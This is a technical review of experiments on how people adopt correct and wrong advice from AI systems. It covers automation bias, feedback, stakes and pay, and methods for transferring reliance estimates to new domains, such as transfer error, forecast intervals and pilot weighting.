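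A session average can mislead in two ways. If adoption of wrong advice climbs steadily from 20% to 50%, the average is 35%, but people who keep using the AI will start from about 50%. The average can also mislead when experimenters decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice, because participants who see it on half of their cases get only half the exposure they would get at work. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more often the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and full exposure adds 20 points to the chance of agreement, a long trial that shows advice on half of the cases understates the tool's benefit by 6 points. In their model of alert fatigue, where each error people see makes them agree less, the same design overstates the benefit.

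One recommended design is a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. On any given day, the experimenter can compare new users with experienced ones, and people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. The staggered starts are the most useful part for estimating reliance coefficients, because they show whether new and experienced users adopt the same advice at different rates.

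The design needs at least 60 participants for 30 starting and stopping points, and far more for precise estimates. In simulations of automation bias, it estimated the global effect better than case-by-case randomisation once there were about 175 decision-makers if exposure mattered a lot, or about 3,700 if it mattered little. A researcher who wants only the global effect does better by giving each person the AI on every case or on none. The framework also assumes that the algorithm stays the same and gives a single recommendation, which excludes most uses of language models.

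### Feedback on who was right

Most of the published evidence comes from studies that gave people little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 human-AI meta-analysis. In the August 2026 version of their re-analysis, they found that the typical study had one session and no practice trials, and that the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers during the main task, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

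Berger and colleagues compared experiments with and without such feedback. Their outcome measure is the performance of people with AI minus that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better, in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
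| With AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all experiments, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), with an 84% probability that it is positive. Among experiments with explanations, the difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that it is positive. Without explanations, the data slightly favour no difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. That is plausible, but the 24 effect sizes with both features come from only four studies, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. The estimates also measure performance, so they don't show which adoption rate changed.

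A more recent experiment did assign feedback at random. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. In the third experiment, 420 students read a language model's arguments for the right answer on all of the first four questions with advice, or for the wrong answer on all four. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the model's arguments always opposed a right answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average), so the share of students who switched to the wrong answer is a wrong-advice adoption rate.

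| Form of advice and record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The rate ranges from 6% to 67% on the same set of questions, with students from the same university. This range is wider than the gap between the ten pooled datasets and the most extreme film experiment.

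Feedback made people more likely to adopt the final wrong answer when the model had been right before, and less likely when it had been wrong. Across both cases, the conversation groups adopted that answer an average of 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without. A pooled analysis that recorded only whether a study gave feedback would therefore find no effect on reliance, although feedback had a large effect in each case. The analyst also needs to know what the feedback revealed about the AI.

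Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. Their first two experiments mostly fit this, but the rise from 38% to 67% in the third suggests that a good record can also build trust. Without feedback, four wrong arguments in a row made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, and in the second experiment the success rates were 90%, 88% and 89% for models that had been right on all, half or none of the earlier questions. Five short conversations can't show what would happen over months, when some errors become apparent without feedback.

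### Errors and difficulty

When an AI gets worse, people may take time to notice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. In one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. Before the drop, these participants chose good moves 70% of the time. That fell to 21% in the next five trials, about what they would have scored by following every suggestion, and rose to 33% in the last five. Their first answers, given before the advice, showed no similar drop. An adoption rate measured just after such a change would mostly reflect habits people had formed with the earlier, better AI.

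*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reliance on an AI depends on which tasks it fails on. Current models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram it drew successfully. The auction's rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

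Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If people bid the expected reward, these bids imply that they put the tool's chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool's observed success rate fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%, while the implied belief fell by only 12 points. The bids also reflect participants' doubts about their own prompts, so the change in bids is more informative than their level.

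Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25). The estimated difference and its standard error were both about one cent, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of two additional errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

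How difficult the question is for the person seems to matter more. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students first discussed with the model a question they had answered with high confidence. Those who disagreed with the model adopted 84% of its correct answers and 57% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. In the last conversation of the first experiment, about a question they had been unsure of, students who disagreed adopted 76% of correct answers and 82% of wrong ones. The difference between the last two rates could be chance, but the students had evidently lost most of their ability to tell good advice from bad. Transferring a single d′ for "science questions" would therefore give a wrong estimate for one of these sets.

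### Stakes and pay

A simple theory predicts how costs should affect reliance. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts if

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of answering alone. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept answers from any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. Raising the reward to 60 pence raises the threshold to 78%. People with more at stake should therefore accept less advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

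*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found a tendency in the opposite direction. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and later with advice from an image classifier that was right on 70% of cases. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The raised-stakes group could earn £4.50, needed higher accuracy to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

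| Median over participants | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (adoption of correct advice) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Relative self-reliance (right answers kept despite wrong advice) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.054 |

The typical participant accepted 58% of wrong advice under low stakes and 67% under raised stakes. This difference was not significant, but the final error rate on cases that the AI got wrong, a broader measure of overreliance, was significantly higher under raised stakes. Each participant saw only 12 wrong recommendations, and not all of them count towards self-reliance, so the individual scores are noisy. Both groups gave the diagnoses the same median importance rating, which suggests that the change in stakes may not have felt large.

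The raised-stakes group took longer over its decisions. Johnson reports that people in this group deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but the published odds ratios suggest that decision time made almost no difference for them. Under low stakes, an extra standard deviation of decision time was linked to about triple the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09). The adjustment for raised stakes multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives 0.99.

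Changing what participants were paid for had a much larger effect. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify blurred images within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and either accepted it or classified the image themselves. With the usual payment for correct answers, they accepted 50.5% of the AI's answers. They accepted 13.0% when half of the payment became a bonus for classifying the image correctly themselves, and 19.9% when a larger bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure.

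Much of the first drop was a change in how people gave their answers. Many participants chose to solve the image but then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. When those answers are included, the share of final answers that matched the AI's fell by only about 7 to 9 points, depending on how the paper calculates the rate of copying. Some of these matches will be genuine agreement rather than copying.

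Pay also had mixed effects in the film and cognitive-surrender experiments. The theory identifies costs that could matter, but it does not reliably predict the effect of higher stakes.

### A fixed trait or a stable rule

In the conversations with feedback, the AI's earlier record changed adoption of wrong advice by 46 points, with a standard error of about 9. A reliance coefficient therefore can't be a fixed trait of people in a domain that each study measures with some noise. If it were, assigning people at random to different conditions of the same task would change it by no more than sampling error.

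On another reading, the coefficient comes from a rule whose inputs include how accurate people think the AI is, how sure they are of their own answer, and how much they want to avoid effort and mistakes. This also fits the results without feedback, where reliance stayed the same because people learned little about the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment in which an AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21" and participants got no feedback. On average, they showed no learning. The paper suggests that they followed a rule with considerable inertia, which gave weight to their confidence and to whether the advice confirmed what they already thought.

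One rule can produce many coefficients, as a small example shows. In a task with two possible answers, people are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% sure of their first answers, with 100 answers at each level, and their confidence matches how often they are right. They know how accurate the AI is, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. They all adopt contrary advice if the AI's accuracy is higher than their confidence.

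Of the 500 first answers, 125 are wrong and 375 are right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, people switch to its answer when they are 55% or 65% sure of their own. Those two confidence levels account for 80 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones, so people adopt 64% of correct contrary advice (80/125) and 32% of wrong contrary advice (120/375).

| AI's accuracy | Correct-advice adoption rate | Wrong-advice adoption rate | d′ | c |
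|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 64% | 32% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 84% | 52% | 0.94 | −0.52 |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 1.09 | −1.21 |

The people and the rule are the same in every row, but all four coefficients change. An analyst who measured the 15% with the 60% accurate AI and applied it to the 80% accurate one would predict that wrong advice leads people to give up a right answer in 2.2% of cases. The true figure is 7.8%, up from 4.4% with the weaker AI, even though the stronger AI makes half as many errors. People's overall accuracy still rises, from 76% to 84%, because they also accept far more correct advice.

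To predict reliance in a new setting, the analyst would have to transfer the rule and measure its inputs there: how sure people are, how often they are right at each level of confidence, how accurate they believe the AI to be, and how much effort and errors matter to them. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy affect reliance separately from its actual accuracy. If people assume that every AI is right 80% of the time and never find out otherwise, they will adopt 52% of wrong advice from each of the four AIs. Experiments without feedback would then make the rate look like a fixed trait, but it would change once people at work began to learn about the AI's mistakes. Real people probably respond less sharply than the rule implies, as the small drop in bids for the diagram tool suggests.

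In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a version of this approach for fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each. The researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI's displayed probability is x. They used V(x) to predict accuracy under five policies, such as hiding the AI's assessment or letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured in a second experiment.

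The same function can be used with a different AI. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues kept V(x) and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. They predicted that the best division of labour would still give people some cases, but would be negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. They did not test this prediction with new participants. Displaying a probability for each case helps the method, because people then don't have to learn the AI's accuracy from experience.

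V(x) describes people's accuracy and does not separate the two adoption rates. It also comes from one task, and the predictions assume that a person responds to a given probability in the same way when the policy changes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this assumption typically fails when the human's and the AI's information overlap in ways that the correct answer doesn't account for. In the ten pooled datasets, people and AI tended to fail on the same cases, so a function estimated with one AI may be inaccurate for another whose mistakes overlap less with people's.

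## Predicting reliance in a domain that was not measured

When researchers say that a coefficient transfers to a new domain, they may mean that the effect keeps its direction, that its size stays about the same, or that a prediction based on the original estimate is good enough for some decision. These claims need different evidence. For example, an effect can keep its direction but change so much in size that a hospital can't use the original estimate for planning. A prediction can also be well off and still lead the hospital to the right choice.

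### Direction and size

An adoption rate can't be negative, so the claim about direction applies to slopes and differences. Even a well-established average may not settle the direction in the next study. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of a meta-analysis of how people respond to AI and to humans, covers 440 effect sizes from 72 articles. On average people respond less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.29). But the prediction interval for a new effect runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of new ones would favour AI. (The outcomes mix feelings, beliefs and behaviour, so this average is not itself a reliance coefficient.)

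In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with exaggerated confidence, the direction of the effect transferred better than its size. Their model of American participants predicted that the exaggeration would raise final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and the share of responses that people revised by 9.1 points. Among new British participants, accuracy rose by 5.2 points and the share of revised responses by 14.3 points over two tasks. Among new Americans, the share of revised responses rose by only 3.3 points over four tasks. Each version of each task had only about 25 people, so some of this spread is chance.

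### Assumptions behind reusing a number

*External Validity* (2015) quotes Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements an experimental effect generalises. For reliance, the populations are the users, the treatment is the AI's advice and the measurement is the coefficient. Anyone who reuses a coefficient in a new domain assumes that all four match the original experiment well enough.

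The definition has to be the same in both domains, and the analyst must also decide which version of the coefficient to hold constant. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) discusses this choice for treatment effects in clinical trials. The pooled adoption rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice differ by 14 percentage points, with a ratio of 1.7 and an odds ratio of about 2.06. If people in a new domain adopt 40% of wrong advice, a constant difference predicts that they adopt 54% of correct advice, a constant odds ratio predicts 58%, and a constant ratio predicts 68%. At most one of these predictions can be right, and the original data don't show which.

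The tool's design has to match as well. A reliance rate measured with software that shows advice on every case doesn't apply to a chatbot that staff open when they like.

Comparable users are hard to find for most professional settings, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A difference between users can also affect one coefficient but not another. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, in both groups (44.4% and 45.1%). The advisers must also be comparable in their accuracy, in how they present advice and in what users believe about them.

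The hardest assumption to defend is that no unmeasured cause of reliance differs between the domains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In a randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Few reliance experiments record how much effort it takes to overrule the AI or who is blamed for a mistake, and both could easily differ between a hospital and a bank.

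An analyst can adjust for measured causes of reliance. If people in the new domain are less sure of their answers, for example, the analyst can estimate adoption at each level of confidence and reweight the results to fit the new users. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes many such methods, along with tests for differences between the people studied and the people of interest. These methods need data from the new domain, such as the users' confidence and sometimes their accuracy without AI, and they can't correct for causes that nobody recorded. In the experiment on heart disease and football, adjusting for confidence slightly widened the gap between the two tasks.

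### Measuring the error of a transferred prediction

Since nobody can list every difference between two domains, another approach is to check how well past predictions carried over from one domain to another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this by fitting a model to data from one or more domains, using it unchanged in another, and measuring the error in three ways.

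Suppose a pooled estimate says that people adopt 33.2% of correct contrary advice, but in the new domain they adopt 62%. Counting each adoption as 1 and each rejection as 0, the average squared error of the prediction is 0.62 × (1 − 0.332)² + 0.38 × 0.332², or about 0.32. Predicting the true rate of 62% would still give an error of 0.24, because individual choices vary. Suppose also that a model that uses each person's confidence could reduce the error to 0.20 when fitted to the new domain.

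| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | error of the transferred model in the new domain | 0.32 |
| Normalised transfer error | transfer error ÷ error of the best available model fitted to the new domain | 0.32 ÷ 0.20 = 1.6 |
| Transfer deterioration | transfer error ÷ error of the same model refitted to the new domain | 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 1.35 |

Normalised transfer error makes domains comparable when behaviour is harder to predict in some than in others. Transfer deterioration measures how much refitting a model on local data would improve its predictions. A model that predicts badly everywhere would have a large transfer error but little deterioration, so refitting it would help little.

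The deterioration is only 1.35, even though the prediction missed the adoption rate by 29 points, because most of the squared error comes from the unpredictability of single choices. A hospital may not care about that unpredictability. Andrews and colleagues note that an analyst can instead define the error as the difference between the predicted and actual coefficients, and the rest of the method still works.

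### Forecast intervals

To say how large the error might be in a domain with no data, the analyst uses the domains that do have data:

1. From the n observed domains, choose r for training and fit the model to them.
2. Measure its error on one of the remaining domains.
3. Repeat this for every possible choice of training and test domains.
4. Choose a high quantile τ, such as the 95th percentile, and use the errors at τ and 1 − τ as the ends of the interval.

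Andrews and colleagues prove that the error in a new domain falls inside this interval with a probability of at least

2τ × (n − r) ÷ (n + 1) − 1

If only the upper limit matters, the guarantee is τ × (n − r) ÷ (n + 1). Neither result requires a normal distribution or a large number of domains.

The proof works by counting the ways to pick r training domains and one test domain from n + 1 domains, the n old ones plus the new one. A share (n − r) ÷ (n + 1) of these picks leaves out the new domain, and the analyst can observe only the errors from those picks. At least a share τ of the observed errors lie below the upper limit. The proof makes no assumption about the errors that involve the new domain, so in the worst case they all lie above the limit.

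This argument requires the domains to be exchangeable, meaning that any of the n + 1 was equally likely to be the one without data. Exchangeability fails if researchers choose where to experiment for reasons related to the result. Andrews and colleagues cite a series of energy-conservation experiments in which the first sites had characteristics correlated with the size of the effect. Reliance researchers likewise favour domains where experiments are easy to run, so it is doubtful that other domains are exchangeable with hotel reviews and deepfakes.

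The theorem also has a version that allows limited violations of its assumptions. Suppose that each kind of domain is between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely to be the target as to be among those studied. The analyst then has to reweight the observed errors and replace n + 1 in the formula with n + Γ². With 44 domains, one training domain and τ = 0.95, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70% if Γ is 2. No value of Γ is large enough to cover a target domain in which researchers would never have run an experiment.

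### Prospect theory and random forests

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to risk preferences. Their data came from 14 papers in which participants stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The participants formed 44 groups, each treated as a domain. One of the models was cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters for how people value money and weigh probabilities. Another was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and contains no theory of choice.

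The random forest usually predicted slightly better than prospect theory when both models were fitted and tested within the same group. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times as large as the random forest's. When the models were trained on one group and tested on another, prospect theory predicted better.

| Model | Normalised transfer error, 81% forecast interval |
|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 |
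| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 |

Both models sometimes predicted a new group almost as well as the best model fitted to that group, but the random forest's errors could be much larger.

The gap in raw transfer error disappeared when Andrews and colleagues used only 30 groups from one international study, in which nearly all participants had valued the same 27 lotteries. They conclude that the random forest had more trouble with unfamiliar lotteries than with unfamiliar people. In their example, people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and both a simple economic model and a decision tree can fit that answer. The economic model then predicts a value of just under $11 for a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, while the tree still predicts $3. But if a new group values the original lottery at $4, both models predict $3 and are equally wrong.

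A pooled adoption rate gives the same prediction in every domain. A rule that relates adoption to people's confidence and the AI's accuracy can make a sensible prediction when people are less confident, or the AI is more accurate, than in the pooled experiments. The rule loses this advantage if people in the new domain respond differently at the same level of confidence.

### What a small pool can guarantee

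Reliance research has far fewer than 44 comparable domains. The table shows the highest two-sided guarantee possible with one training domain. Reaching that guarantee requires an interval that covers nearly the whole range of observed errors.

| Observed domains | Highest guarantee |
|---|---|
| 6 | 43% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 19 | 80% |
| 39 | 90% |

The ten pooled datasets fall in the third row if each counts as a separate domain, and in the second if datasets that share a subject are merged. The actual coverage may well be higher, but proving that would require further assumptions about how domains vary. With six domains and a Γ of 2, there is no guarantee.

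Training on more domains usually improves the predictions but leaves fewer combinations for testing them. With five of six domains used for training, the highest probability the formula can guarantee for the upper limit is 14%, and it guarantees nothing for a two-sided interval. Leaving out one study at a time therefore describes past errors well but gives no useful guarantee about the next one.

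### Leaving out one study at a time

In the six invented studies from the resampling example, correct-advice adoption rates ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. In the table below, each study's predicted rate is the average of the other five studies' rates. The last two columns show the accuracy with advice that the earlier formula gives for these rates, assuming a person who is right 70% of the time alone, an AI that is right 77% of the time and a wrong-advice adoption rate of 20%.

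| Actual rate | Predicted rate | Actual minus predicted | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 | 76.4% | 71.4% |
| 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.12 | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| 0.33 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.47 | 0.36 | +0.11 | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| 0.62 | 0.33 | +0.29 | 74.4% | 81.1% |

The root mean square of the errors in the third column is 0.16. Predicting each study from only one other study gives 0.21, so pooling helps. But even hundreds more studies with the same spread would only lower the error to about 0.15.

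The largest error shifts the predicted accuracy by about 6.7 points. Whether that matters depends on the decision. If the hospital were deciding whether to show the advice at all, it would make the right choice in all six cases, because every predicted and actual accuracy in the table is above the 70% that people reach alone.

Now suppose it is choosing between a person with advice and the AI alone, which is right 77% of the time. All six predictions for a person with advice are below 77%, so it would choose the AI each time. In the last two studies, however, people with advice were right more than 77% of the time, so the same estimates would lead to the wrong choice in two cases out of six.

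### Tests with real data

No published study appears to pool AI-advice experiments, resample them by study and then apply the estimate to a domain it left out. Berger and colleagues come closest, but they fitted and checked their model on the same ten datasets. Other published figures allow rougher tests.

Vodrahalli and colleagues built their predictive model on data from four tasks with the same design and instructions. People revised their answers on 56% of trials for cities, 52% for paintings, 48% for incomes and 35% for sarcasm. Predicting each task's rate from the average of the other three gives errors of up to 17 percentage points, with a root-mean-square error of 11. Differences in design can't explain these errors, so standardising experiments would not by itself make a reliance rate measured in one domain apply to another.

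The four medical studies that Cabitza and colleagues compared give a more mixed result. When each study's adoption rates are predicted from those of the other three, the root mean square error is about 31 percentage points for correct advice but only 4 or 5 for wrong advice. These predictions use approximate rates derived from the figures in their paper and average the three endoscopy tasks into one. If the reviewer working alone would also have made 43% of the AI's errors, as in the first worked example, an error of 4 or 5 points changes the predicted share of AI errors that get past the reviewer by two or three points, which a hospital might find acceptable.

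This success depends heavily on which studies are in the pool. All four studies came from one research group and tested clinicians in their own specialties. The rates at which those clinicians adopted wrong advice would have badly underestimated the 74% loss of right answers among unpaid people who saw wrong advice about films.

The accurate predictions in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were for new policies on the same task, so they don't test transfer between domains. Conditions were also favourable, because human and AI information overlapped little. The correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The information that radiologists and an AI get from the same blurred image might overlap much more.

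### Who benefits from AI, in photographs and X-rays

A paper from November 2026 re-estimates two coefficients in a domain very different from the original one. In the original experiment, Caplin and colleagues had online participants judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Among equally accurate participants, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.

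Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in public data on 227 radiologists who had assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions for 15 findings, such as pneumonia and rib fractures. Martin measured ability as a radiologist's accuracy without AI. The calibration score was the negative of the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so higher is better. Both measures excluded the case whose improvement the regression was explaining, because otherwise one unlucky reading would have made a radiologist look both less able and more improved by the AI.

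| Regression | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Ability and calibration | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |
| Both, using only the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI | −0.57 (p = 0.003) | +0.52 (p = 0.013) |

Each figure is the change in the benefit from AI, in percentage points of accuracy, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait. Both coefficients have the same sign as in the photograph task, and this holds in each of the three experimental designs. This is decent evidence that the direction transfers from lay people to experts. The evidence is stronger for ability than for calibration, because the p-value for calibration rises to 0.054 when each radiologist gets equal weight and to 0.24 with another common measure of calibration. Martin also co-authored the original study, so a test by another team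 would be valuable.

Part of the calibration result may reflect confidence alone. If two overconfident radiologists are equally accurate, the better calibrated one is the less confident one, and less confident people tend to take more advice.

The paper gives less evidence about the size of the coefficients, because Martin estimated new ones from the radiologists and did not use the old ones to predict their results. The two studies also used different regressions, which makes their coefficients hard to compare.

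Even coefficients fitted to the radiologists would do little to help a hospital choose who should get the AI. Accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points on average, from 90.1% to 90.6%, and the two traits together explain less than 1% of the variation in improvement across individual readings. The traits also tend to occur together but have opposite effects, so a radiologist one standard deviation above average on both would gain only about 0.2 points less than an average colleague. Both coefficients predict changes in accuracy, so neither can be read as an adoption rate.

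### Adding a local pilot

A hospital doesn't have to choose between relying on other people's experiments and running a full one of its own. It can run a small pilot and combine the result with the pooled estimate, giving each a weight according to its precision:

weight of the pilot = variance of the pooled prediction ÷ (variance of the pooled prediction + variance of the pilot)

The six invented studies predict a correct-advice adoption rate of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.161 (a variance of 0.026). Suppose the pilot has 40 trials in which correct advice contradicts the first answer, and staff adopt the advice in 60% of them. If the trials are independent, the pilot's variance is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40, or 0.006. The pilot's weight is then 0.026 ÷ (0.026 + 0.006), about 81%, and the combined estimate is 0.38 + 0.81 × (0.60 − 0.38), or about 0.56.

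Adding the pooled estimate to the pilot reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.077 to 0.070. That makes all six studies together worth about nine independent trials with the hospital's own staff, even though each study contained 1,000 trials. Each study measured reliance precisely among its own participants, but how far the hospital differs from them is unknown.

The hospital would need about 190 cases to get 40 trials in which the AI contradicts a person's wrong answer with correct advice, since this happened in 21% of cases in the ten pooled datasets. Wrong advice contradicted a right answer in only 13% of cases, so 40 of those trials would take about 310.

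The calculation also assumes independent trials, but a person's tenth answer adds less information than a colleague's first. The earlier variance factor for trials within a study, 1 + (M − 1) × ρ, applies here too, with M as the number of trials per person and ρ as the correlation between one person's trials. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.25 in individual adoption rates, as in the earlier example, which makes ρ about 0.26.

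| Source of the 40 trials | Equivalent independent trials | Weight of the pilot | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, 1 trial each | 40 | 81% | 0.56 |
| 8 people, 5 trials each | 20 | 68% | 0.53 |
| 4 people, 10 trials each | 12 | 56% | 0.50 |
| 2 people, 20 trials each | 7 | 42% | 0.47 |

An analyst who ignored this would give the results from two enthusiastic doctors nearly twice the weight they should have. It can also affect the choice between a person with advice and the AI alone. With the accuracies used earlier, people with advice are as accurate as the AI if they adopt 44% of correct contrary advice. If 40 people in a pilot adopt 60% of such advice, the chance that the true rate is below 44% is about 5%. If the pilot has only four people and the same observed rate, the chance is 28%.

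Published experiments have the same problem. The 206 contrary-advice trials in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* came from 27 people, and the paper's analysis allows for clustering by participant. With the same ρ and equal numbers of trials per person, the 206 trials would carry about as much information as 76 independent trials. A pilot needs a variety of cases as well as people.
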